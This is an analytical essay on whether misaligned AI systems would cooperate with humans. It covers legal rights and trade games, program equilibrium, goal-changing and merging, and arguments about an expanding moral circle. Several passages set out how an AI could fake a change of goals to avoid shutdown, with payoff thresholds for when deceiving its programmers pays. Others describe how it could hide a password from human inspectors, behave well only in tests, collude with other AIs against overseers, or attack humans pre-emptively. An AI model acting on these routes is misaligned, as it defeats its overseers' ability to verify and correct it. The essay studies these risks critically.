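An agent can find theft useful without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose a theft is worth 10 points and the thief has a 40% chance of being caught and losing the loot. A purely self-interested agent will steal unless the penalty for being caught is more than 15 points, on top of losing the loot. The law would not deter a paperclip-maximizing agent too strong for any court to punish that heavily.

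The argument from obsolescence is similarly incomplete. An AI system that expects to be replaced has reason to support a rule that protects old AI systems. But a rule that protected old AI systems and not humans would serve it equally well, unless it expected one exception to lead to others.

### Why present law could lead to conflict

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, work out in more detail than Hanson or Barnett how legal rights would change each side's incentives. They consider AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans and that can anticipate what others will do. They also assume these systems are moderately powerful, meaning strong enough to have some chance of escaping human control but weak enough that an all-out conflict would be risky.

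Under present law, an AI system is property. A company that owns a misaligned one will want to delete it, retrain it or replace it with one that serves the company better, and courts and police will side with the company. Any of these would prevent the AI system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to disempower humans first. Humans can anticipate this, which gives them another reason to act quickly. The company benefits from a shutdown, but much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

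Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the payoffs below, which list the AI system's payoff first. A human "attack" includes shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which the uncooperative choice is to attack rather than to keep the goods. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order rests on assumptions about conflict: the winner can use what the loser would have used, attacking is better than being attacked, and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided strike. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

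Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help here, because they already expect to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose this right raises the payoff of an AI system that obeys exploitative humans from 0 to 1,500, and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The system would rather obey than fight, since fighting gives it 1,000. Humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone, since leaving it alone gives them 3,000.

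But if humans could gain only 3,999 from a one-sided attack, no such arrangement would work, because the AI system has to get more than 1,000 and humans have to keep more than 3,000, which adds up to more than the 3,999 available. The right also benefits AI systems only at humans' expense, so an AI system has reason to suspect that humans will withdraw the right later.

### What a contract changes

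No court could enforce a contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court and nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose enforceable contracts for ordinary goods and services. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals.

Without a court, each exchange has exactly the payoffs of the warehouse game. With a court, a cheat has to pay damages and both sides bear some of the cost of the dispute, so Salib and Goldstein give each of them 2. The warehouse game becomes:

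| | Stamp agent ships | Stamp agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip agent ships** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Paperclip agent keeps** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Shipping is now the better choice whatever the other agent does, even if the two never meet again and neither has a reputation to protect. But the agents need a court that can find out what happened and make the loser pay.

A right to make contracts is of little use to an AI system without a right to hold property, because anyone could take what it had earned. It also needs to be able to sue people who damage it, or people could get good terms by threatening to damage it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because a debtor in the Inquisition's prison couldn't repay them.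 The persecution continued even though it hurt Portugal's trade, so the example also shows that the gains from commerce don't always protect the people who produce them.

### Why the trades have to be small and frequent

Courts can enforce small trades, but a trade earns each side only 3 points, while an attack earns the attacker 5,000. Salib and Goldstein answer that the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack ends all dealings. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have got by attacking.

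The model overstates how easily trade deters an attack. A party that attacks gets 5,000 points in total, however late it attacks, as if it gave up everything it had earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep those earnings, so only the prospect of losing future trades could deter it. The 5,000 points also have to include everything the winner will ever earn from what it seizes. As with the captured warehouse, no number of trades would deter an attack if the winner could earn as much by itself.

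Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting too, and they say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the parties discount the future heavily enough, no number of trades is sufficient. An endless series of trades worth 3 points each is worth at least 5,000 points now only if the discount factor from one trade to the next is at least 0.9994. Parties that trade once a day would have to value a payoff a year from now at 80% or more of the same payoff today, and parties that trade once a week would have to value it at 97% or more. So even very small trades can keep the peace between moderately patient agents, but only if the trades are frequent.

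Peace isn't guaranteed even then. If one side expects the other to attack, it does better by attacking, because that gives it 1,000 points instead of 0. Each side therefore has to be confident enough that the other will trade. How confident depends on what the future trades are worth:

| Value of the trades still to come | Least chance that the other side will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
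| 9,000 | 20% |

A slight suspicion could still start a war soon after trade becomes worth more than attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could reduce this suspicion by granting AI systems rights early, before they can attack. Humans could take everything such weak systems produce, so letting the systems keep part of it would be a sacrifice, and therefore a believable sign that humans intend to cooperate.

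There is some evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade and conflict counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence supports the claim that trade can restrain people who need each other, but it all comes from humans dealing with other humans, whose work was hard to replace. We can't infer much from it about an agent that could easily replace its partners.

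### When the stronger side needs nothing

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. But if the AI system is certain to win and the war destroys nothing, it expects to get everything, and humans can't offer it anything better. If it doesn't need human work either, rights give it no reason for restraint. Salib and Goldstein write that "[w]e are dead either way" if the first candidates for rights are already this powerful.

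Trade could also help a system become that powerful. An AI system with property rights can buy computing power, weapons or influence. If rights only delayed a conflict, humans might no longer be able to win it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore also give AI systems duties, such as reporting how they use their computing power and not improving themselves without human oversight. They would deny AI systems any right to privacy or to copy themselves freely.

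They think a system would have to be extremely powerful before it stopped having reasons to cooperate. It would need either to defeat humans while losing almost nothing, before they could destroy the things it wanted, or to have practically unlimited time, energy and computing power. The first condition is hard to meet, because humans might be able to wreck the factories that make advanced chips even while losing a war.

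But a system can stop needing humans long before its resources are unlimited. This happens once machines can do the work it buys from people, and building and running those machines costs less than the land and energy people need to live. At first the system might still have to trade for the computers humans own, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this reason for peace lasts only until the system has acquired them.

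## The case from agents that can read and bind one another

Courts and the prospect of future trades deter cheating because cheaters can expect to suffer for it later. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that agents could cooperate without either, even in a single encounter, if each could tell beforehand how the other would decide. In the warehouse game, the paperclip agent does better by keeping its goods because its choice has no effect on the stamp agent's. If the stamp agent could see what sort of agent it was dealing with, and shipped only to agents that would ship in return, an agent that would keep its goods would not receive the stamp agent's shipment.

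### Becoming an agent that others will deal with

The philosopher David Gauthier made this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by comparing two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action that best serves its goals given what the other agent does, so it defects in a prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with agents it expects to cooperate, and defects against the rest. Gauthier claimed that a purely self-interested agent would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because others would then make deals with it that they would not make with a straightforward maximiser.

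Gauthier would clearly be right if agents could read each other perfectly, and wrong if they couldn't read each other at all. He thought people were somewhere in between, so his argument depends on how often they misread each other. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent gets 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, it wrongly cooperates with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect.

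An agent that never cooperates and never exploits anybody gets 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 whenever it cooperates with its own kind, and loses 1/3 whenever a straightforward maximiser exploits it, so on average it gets

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever it exploits somebody, so it gets

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The constrained maximiser does better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*. Dividing by *rq* gives

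*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers only if they recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximisers exploit them. If *p* is 60% and *q* is 20%, for example, both kinds get 0.4.

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |
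| 1% | 101 |

Constrained maximisers therefore do well once they are common, but have trouble getting started. If they make up 10% of the population, they do well only if straightforward maximisers fool them less than about 9% of the time, even if they always recognise each other. Like Axelrod's clusters of tit-for-tat players, they do better if they mostly meet their own kind.

Some philosophers object that a disposition can be rational to acquire but irrational to act on, because a constrained maximiser would still get more by defecting once the other agent has committed itself. Gauthier replied that if the disposition is rational, so are the actions that express it. This dispute matters less for predicting what an AI system will do, because a system that can rewrite itself to ensure that it cooperates will cooperate, whether or not doing so is rational.

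A more practical difficulty is that the formula treats *p* and *q* as fixed. A straightforward maximiser benefits from a higher *q*, so it has a reason to get better at appearing to be a constrained maximiser.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs are the clearest example of agents whose dispositions others can read. Suppose the paperclip agent and the stamp agent each send a program to play the warehouse game once, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by sending a different one. According to *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that both players send a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Each player then gets 3 points, and a player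 that sends any other program gets at most 1 because its opponent defects.

This cooperation breaks down easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds even a comment to its code, the other player's program will defect.

A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. But if both programs do this, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever reaches a decision. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a solution in which a program occasionally acts without simulating. Suppose each program cooperates outright 5% of the time, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. On average, the chain of simulations ends at the twentieth program, which cooperates, and every program before it copies that choice. Two such programs therefore always cooperate.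 A program that always defects against one of them gets 5 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.2.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used proofs instead of simulations. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

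It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and the other needs the same proof about it. Mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation. But they do cooperate, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose a set of axioms can prove the statement "if there is a proof of X, then X is true". By Löb's theorem, the axioms can then prove X itself. The argument goes as follows:

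1. Let X be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If there is a proof of X, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates. Each will then cooperate, which makes X true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can prove it. In other words, it can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove X.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

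FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or somewhat different axioms. A real program would have to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* shows that two copies of a FairBot with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

Whether such programs cooperate depends on what they do when they find no proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also considers a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When two of these programs meet and can search long enough, the same reasoning gives each a proof that the other will defect, so both defect, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. Against a program with FairBot's rule,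 this program cooperates and its opponent defects.

### What happens to those who cooperate unconditionally

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, since FairBot would score more by defecting against those programs. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

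Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the person does. This can be described as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates and the person could cooperate in return by spreading it. Nobody thinks the person should. The virus's behaviour doesn't depend on a prediction of what the person will do, so the person gains nothing by cooperating.

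An agent that reasons like PrudentBot will spare a weaker party only if that party's behaviour depends on whether the agent will spare it. The agent therefore won't spare a party that can't predict its behaviour, or one that would cooperate anyway.

Even programs that can read each other won't necessarily cooperate. Barasz and colleagues don't think their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single round, partly because perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites folk theorems showing that program games, like repeated games, have many equilibria, some of which favor one player over another. FairBot's method doesn't help agents choose how to share a gain.

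### Reasoning from similarity

Agents that are alike enough may not need to read each other's code to cooperate. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport, who later submitted tit for tat to Axelrod's tournaments, argued that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate in a single round. Barasz and colleagues quote a comparison with two good students who work out the same sum and get the same answer. Two rational players in the same position will likewise make the same choice. They will either both ship or both keep, and both do better if they ship. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*.

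The argument doesn't require the players to be identical. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks the stamp agent has a chance *s* of making the same choice it does, whichever choice that is. Shipping is then worth 3*s*, and keeping is worth 5(1 − *s*) + *s*. Shipping is better if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Many decision theorists reject this calculation because the paperclip agent's choice doesn't cause the stamp agent's, and whatever the stamp agent does, the paperclip agent gets more by keeping. On the superrational view, an agent should consider what it can expect if it is the kind of agent that ships, including what its partner will choose. Even on that view, an agent shouldn't ship just because its partner is likely to. If the stamp agent ships 90% of the time whatever the paperclip agent does, the paperclip agent can expect 4.6 points from keeping and 2.7 from shipping.

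Superrationality requires agents to make decisions in the same way, but their final goals can differ. A paperclip agent and a stamp agent that run the same planning software could therefore reason their way to cooperation. Humans and advanced AI systems would probably decide in very different ways, so superrationality gives much less support to cooperation between them. An AI system might also be able to predict a person very well while the person could hardly predict it at all. In that case, the person's choice would not depend on what the AI system was going to do.

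### Changing one's own goals

The agents in these arguments cooperate without changing their final goals. An agent could go further and change its final goals, as Bostrom's promise-keeping agent does. It may even have reason to adopt another agent's goals as its own.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this with a story about an AI system of roughly human-level intelligence that wants only paperclips. Its programmers become frightened and consider turning it off. The system could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires. Later it notices that everybody else still has reason to fear it, and changes the weights to a third each for paperclips,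 its programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. As a result, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

The system may not do as well by keeping its old goal and only acting as though it had changed, because others may respond to the goals themselves. Suppose the system will control 100 units of resources if its programmers leave it running. If it openly keeps its old goal, there is a 10% chance that they will, so it can expect to spend 10 units on paperclips. If it visibly changes its goals so that it will spend half its resources on people, the chance is 90%, so it can expect to spend 45 units on paperclips, more than if it had kept its old goal.

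Miller and colleagues expect an agent to make such a change only if it cares how others will treat it and those others can see at least part of its goals. An AI system that rapidly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its original goal. The main limit on the argument as reassurance for humans is that the strongest systems have the least reason to change.

An agent can also change its goals to become harder to bargain with. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly alters itself so that it would hate to accept less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. If both do this, they fail to agree and get nothing.

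A change of goals may not last, either. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They calculate that all three together could make enough thumbtacks to justify giving up every paperclip, judged by the alliance's shared goals. So they agree, and the paperclip maker voluntarily comes to hate paperclips.

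The paperclip maker could have prevented this by also making itself refuse any later change that would be bad for paperclips. But Miller and colleagues note that partners would have less confidence in an agent whose old goals still influenced what it might become. Humans who persuaded an AI system to care about them would face the same risk as the paperclip maker, because the system might later bargain that concern away unless they had made sure it would refuse.

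### Merging into one agent

Two agents could also replace themselves with a single agent that pursues both their goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this to companies choosing whether to trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company's employees and managers have interests of their own. Dai suggests that merging could be much more attractive for AI systems, because they could build the new agent to want exactly what they had agreed on.

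The two systems might not have to read each other's code. They could design the new agent together, build it where both can watch, transfer their resources to it in small steps, and then shut down. They would still have to check that the new agent was the one they had agreed to build.

They would also have to be careful about how they combined their goals. Suppose the merged agent gives half weight to the number of paperclips and half to the number of stamps. If paperclips take slightly fewer resources to make, it will use everything on paperclips, and the stamp agent will get nothing. To avoid this, the agents could reserve resources for each product, or make additional paperclips count for less as their number grows. Similarly, an AI system that gives half weight to human welfare won't necessarily use half its resources on people.

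Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, uses merging to challenge Robin Hanson's hope that humans could live off their property under a law that robots also need. If AI systems can merge by combining their goals, they would cooperate more completely and wouldn't need that law to keep the peace among themselves. They would then have one less reason to respect human property, and humans couldn't rely on the law to protect them.

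The post also argues that safety measures could put an AI system at a disadvantage. A system that lets humans shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. If merging made systems much more competitive, the controllable ones might lose out.

Both arguments assume that AI systems have goals they can write down and add together. Training doesn't give today's systems such a list, so merging would require either a different kind of AI or a much better understanding of today's kind. AI systems could gradually become better at cooperating without ever combining their goals, in which case they would need laws for longer.

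### Whether others can see the change

Economists have studied the same problem in populations whose preferences evolve. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya modelled agents that meet in random pairs and act on their preferences. Material payoffs, which may differ from what the agents want, determine which preferences spread. An agent could care about its partner's success, but this concern would survive only if it benefited the agent materially.

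They found that if agents can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If agents can't, a stable outcome has to be an equilibrium of the ordinary game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. To see why, suppose everybody in the warehouse game keeps their goods, and then newcomers who like to ship to each other arrive and make up 5% of the population. If the newcomers can recognise their own kind and keep their goods from everybody else, they average 1.1 points and the others average 1, so the newcomers spread. If nobody can tell who is who and the newcomers ship to everybody, they average 0.15 points and the others average 1.2.

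Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's main conclusions also hold when agents can almost always or almost never see each other's preferences. The one exception favours cooperation, because even a tiny chance of seeing a partner's preferences can make some inefficient outcomes unstable.

An agent that chooses its own goals doesn't have to wait for evolution to change them, but its incentives are similar. Miller and colleagues' AI system gives weight to human welfare because its programmers can see that it has done so. If they couldn't, the change would leave it with fewer paperclips and no benefit in return.

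Duclaux and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that get only partial information about each other. If each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, then the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game, however much the players see. For example, if the stamp agent sees only how the paperclip agent's program behaves in tests, and the program can tell a test from a real exchange, the paperclip agent can send a program that ships its goods in tests but keeps them in real exchanges. The stamp agent can prevent this only by making tests indistinguishable from real exchanges or by looking inside the program. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation.

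### An agent that only looks trustworthy

An AI system gives something up when it changes its goals, so it would do even better if it could fool others into thinking it had changed them. Miller and colleagues admit this. The system in their story considers pretending, and decides against it only because its programmers would be too likely to catch it at its current level of intelligence.

In the example with 100 units of resources, the system can expect to spend 45 units on paperclips if it really changes its goals. If it only pretends to change them and its programmers leave it running, it can spend all 100. So it does better by pretending if it has more than a 45% chance of fooling them. The table shows how this threshold depends on how much the system would have to give up, assuming a real change always gives it a 90% chance of being left running.

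| Share of resources the system would spend on people | Pretending pays if the chance of fooling the programmers exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

Humans who ask for less don't need to be as good at detecting a faked change of goals. But they always need some ability to detect one, and this gets harder as the system gets better at deceiving them. A system might also really change its goals but hide a program that would later change them back. Miller and colleagues expect the changed system to look for such a program, since it would no longer want its old goals, but they expect other agents to still worry about it.

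Nate Soares, who co-wrote the model of trade and seizure discussed earlier, thinks the problem is much worse than this. He imagines a person deciding whether to release a paperclip-making superintelligence from a locked box in return for half the universe. The person examines its code, doesn't fully understand it, and guesses that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. Releasing it would then give the person a quarter of the universe on average, which may sound better than the alternatives. But an AI system that intends to cheat would look the same to this person, so the person would release it too, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that keeps its word.

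According to Soares, the system has a reason to keep its word only if the person's decision depends on whether this particular system will keep it. A person who releases it on a guess is like the programs that cooperate unconditionally. Soares accepts that a system with no other way out has an incentive to make itself easy to understand. But it has a stronger incentive to seem easy to understand while hiding something.

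He also describes how a system could cheat humans without losing the trust of more capable agents. It could hide a password in a part of its mind that humans can't understand, and cooperate only with agents that can find it. A superintelligence that examined the system would find the password and could safely make deals with the system.

Soares concludes that bargaining is pointless, because people who understood an AI system well enough to verify its promises could build one that shared their values instead. That seems too strong, because checking something can be much easier than producing it, as with a mathematical proof. An AI system that couldn't otherwise get what it wanted might also redesign itself to be easier to check, and in Miller and colleagues' story the system rewrites its code for this reason. But Soares is right that the check would have to cover a great deal, including what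 the system would do after becoming far more intelligent, and whether it meant the same thing by "human welfare" as people do.

Humans can't currently carry out such a check easily. Levine writes that even the engineers who design AI systems often can't understand how they think, except by reading the text they produce while reasoning, and that newer models can increasingly reason without producing any. AI systems that can read each other's code could verify each other much more easily. Levine warns that they might use this ability to collude undetected against the people they work for.

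## The case from moral reasoning and a widening circle of concern

A weaker party could do without leverage, courts or readable code if the stronger party cared about it for its own sake. Some philosophers and economists think that as agents get better at reasoning, they widen their *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests they count for their own sake. On this view, advanced agents would come to care about humans, no matter how little humans had to offer.

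### Singer's argument

The philosopher Peter Singer, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), traces ethics back to instincts that humans share with other social animals, such as helping relatives and returning favours. Reasoning changed how those instincts could develop. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without explaining the difference, but people who call an act wrong have to explain why. Suppose a woman says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. "Because it benefits me" won't persuade the rest of the tribe, so she needs a reason that everyone could accept, such as that great warriors deserve more nuts. Even if she says this only because she is a great warrior, she has committed herself to giving other great warriors as much, and to taking less when her skills decline.

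Singer argues that this kind of reasoning leads to a principle of giving equal weight to the similar interests of everyone affected. To apply it, you imagine living each of their lives in turn and ask which decision you would prefer overall. In his example, he has agreed to have dinner with three friends when his father phones to say he is ill. Suppose his father would lose 10 points if Singer didn't visit, but if he did, each friend would lose 1 point and Singer would lose 2. Singer should visit, because he and his friends would lose 5 points in total, which is less than the 10 his father would otherwise lose.

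Other principles are impartial too, such as "everyone should pursue their own interests" or "nobody should ever lie". Singer asks why a group should adopt them. If the answer is that they have good effects, everyone's interests are still what matters. If the speaker simply prefers them, that preference counts no more than anybody else's. The remaining possibility is that they are true regardless of anyone's interests. Singer found such truths too mysterious to accept, but in the preface to the 2011 edition he wrote that he would now be more open to objective truth in ethics.

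So far the argument covers only members of the same group. The Bible let Israelites keep foreigners but not each other as slaves, a rule that every Israelite could accept but no Canaanite could. Singer thinks reasoning pushes people past this stage. Someone who has accepted that "it benefits my family" doesn't justify an act will have trouble explaining why "it benefits my society" does. He compares reasoning to an escalator, which people may step onto for a short ride and then find hard to leave before the end. In his view, it leads to concern for every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He expected rational, social beings anywhere, even in a remote galaxy, to tend towards impartiality, although the forces holding them back might be stronger or weaker than ours.

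### Where the escalator could stop

A society can favour itself without contradiction if it accepts that every society may put its own members first. Singer allows something similar for families, since people can have special duties to their own children as long as everyone else has the same duties to theirs. He objects to universal selfishness on the grounds that a group has no reason to adopt a principle that could be disastrous for all its members. Societies of similar strength could reject universal favouritism on the same grounds, because any of them might be the victim. A society that expected to win every conflict would have much less to fear. For that society, harm to the losers would count against the principle only if it already cared about them, or at least wanted to reason from their point of view.

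The example of the tribe's nuts raises a similar difficulty. The woman has to justify herself because she needs the others to accept what she does. Singer says he is asking which morality a group should choose, not what it is rational for one individual to do. A superintelligence that needed nobody's agreement could understand his whole argument and still see no reason to take part.

Impartial concern wouldn't always protect humans, either. If Singer had agreed to dine with nine friends instead of three, visiting his father would have meant a loss of 11 points, which would have outweighed his father's gain. A superintelligence that gave equal weight to everyone's interests might likewise sacrifice human interests when enough other beings stood to gain.

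### Two claims that are easy to confuse with Singer's

According to the theory of *morality as cooperation*, moral rules solve problems that groups face in working together. Groups condemn lying because members who can't trust each other can't cooperate. Farming societies need private land because nobody would plant a field that others could freely harvest, while hunter-gatherers can more easily share land. Groups condemn killing their own members but often praise killing enemies in war. If the theory is right, AI systems that depended on each other would probably develop something like a morality. Humans could rely on it to protect them only as long as the AI systems needed them or had some other reason to treat them as members of the group.

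Singer can accept much of this theory as a history of how ethics began, but he disagrees about what happened next. He thinks reasoning extended ethics beyond the groups that first needed it.

Other people argue that a good reasoner will care about others' interests because those interests help predict cooperation and stability. A ruler who ignores hunger among his subjects may face a revolt, so an intelligent ruler keeps track of their hunger. But this argument gives the subjects' welfare only instrumental value.

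Suppose a factory could save money by dumping waste into a river that a village drinks from. An owner who reasons as Singer does will refuse because the villagers would fall ill. An owner who follows the rules of cooperation will refuse if the villagers belong to the community those rules serve. An owner who merely predicts what people will do will refuse if the villagers might sue or sabotage the factory. Once the factory no longer needs the villagers and they cannot retaliate, only the first owner is sure to keep refusing.

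### Sumner's extrapolation and McCluskey's reply

According to Peter McCluskey's *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, the macroeconomist Scott Sumner sees a pattern in human history of agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that it will continue in AI systems smarter than humans. Sumner debated this view at a conference with the host of Doom Debates (*Will AI Have a Moral Compass?*, 2025) and with Nate Soares. McCluskey adds that the history of life also seems to fit the pattern, since single cells cooperated to form multicellular organisms.

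Sumner apparently doesn't think there are moral facts that any intelligent mind would discover. In a follow-up blog post, *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025), McCluskey reads him as following the philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that moral claims can be true only in a weak sense that depends on a society and its history. That makes the extrapolation harder, because an AI system with a very different history might arrive at a different morality.

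Even so, Sumner expects a misaligned AI system to have better ethics than an aligned one. An AI system built by Nazis, for example, would have cared more about Jews if it hadn't adopted its makers' values. McCluskey thinks this is partly right, but that it probably depends on Nazi morality having contradicted itself, so that a better reasoner could use some Nazi principles to correct others. By this reasoning, an agent that wants only paperclips has no conflicting principles to resolve.

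McCluskey thinks it more than 90% likely that cooperating agents, with an ethical system at least as advanced as ours, will dominate the world. He is less confident that they will include humans, partly because inclusion is harder to measure, and he gives no probability for it. We can judge whether cooperation has been beneficial by fairly objective standards such as life expectancy and economic output. But we judge changes in the moral circle by our present moral standards, so we would see progress even if our culture had spent two centuries following a moral fad.

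Agents that care about others can still treat them in ways they wouldn't choose. McCluskey notes that parents have increasingly restricted children's freedom to wander, like zookeepers who put the animals' safety ahead of their happiness. He finds it easy to imagine AI systems treating humans the same way.

### Who has entered the circle and who has left it

Singer uses inheritance law as one example of a widening circle. In many parts of Europe foreigners could not inherit property, and if a German who owned property in France died, the state took it. The revolutionary National Assembly abolished the French law in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's civil code then limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries gave French citizens the same rights, as in tit for tat. France dropped that condition in 1819. Singer credits the spread of Enlightenment ideas, and the last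 change did go beyond reciprocity. But a state might also drop such a condition to attract foreign buyers, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether moral argument was responsible.

Singer has better evidence in Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of American race relations, published well before the civil rights movement's major legal successes. Myrdal observed that people with racist attitudes had to defend them in discussion against opponents who appealed to principles about all human beings that both sides accepted. He concluded that American society was moving rapidly towards the more general principles. This is close to the process Singer describes, and it worked on people who already accepted the general principles and were embarrassed that their attitudes were inconsistent with them.

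The essayist Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that people who see the circle of moral concern steadily expanding have overlooked everyone who dropped out of it. Ancient Greeks and Romans honoured the wishes of gods, and families made offerings to their dead. Modern people ignore wills when it suits them, and they have burned Egyptian mummies as fuel and ground them up for paint. Snakes were once sacred in many places and are now treated as ordinary animals. Some practices seem to come and go. Parts of northern Europe had little judicial torture before Roman rule, a great deal under it, less after it ended, and more again when states revived Roman law. Those states later abandoned torture.

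Most of these cases don't count against Singer's argument, because on his account gods and graves have no interests. Gwern would reply that this is how a circle shrinks without anyone noticing, since people first decide that nobody is there and then don't count the exclusion as a loss. He borrows an example from C. S. Lewis, who pointed out that people who don't believe in witches deserve no moral credit for not executing them. But by the same reasoning, people who stop making sacrifices to a god because they no longer believe in it haven't become less caring.

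Prisoners are a harder case, because nobody doubts that they can suffer. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008, and an estimate that at least 50,000 men are in solitary confinement in American prisons on any given day. Americans also joke about prison rape and use it as a threat. This shows that a rich, educated society with a long tradition of moral argument can tolerate severe suffering among people it has power over. It doesn't show that prisoners fared better in earlier centuries, when they might have faced flogging or execution.

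Moral concern also varies in how much weight it gives each member of the circle. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* points out that societies usually gave women some moral standing, so much of the moral progress consisted of giving more weight to people already inside the circle. People have even given some beings negative weight, treating the destruction of insect swarms or enemy soldiers as good in itself. An AI system could therefore include humans in its circle and still give them so little weight that almost any other interest would outweigh theirs.

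### Insight, wealth or cost

Even where people's circle of concern has widened, better moral reasoning may not be the cause. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $1 extra for a box of eggs from well-treated hens, but those eggs cost $2 extra. She might start buying them because an argument convinced her that hens matter more than she had thought, making her willing to pay $3. Or she might have become rich enough to pay $3 without caring more about hens. Or the extra cost might have fallen to 50 cents. A historian who saw only her purchases couldn't tell which had happened. A survey asking whether hens matter wouldn't settle it either, because she would probably have said yes all along.

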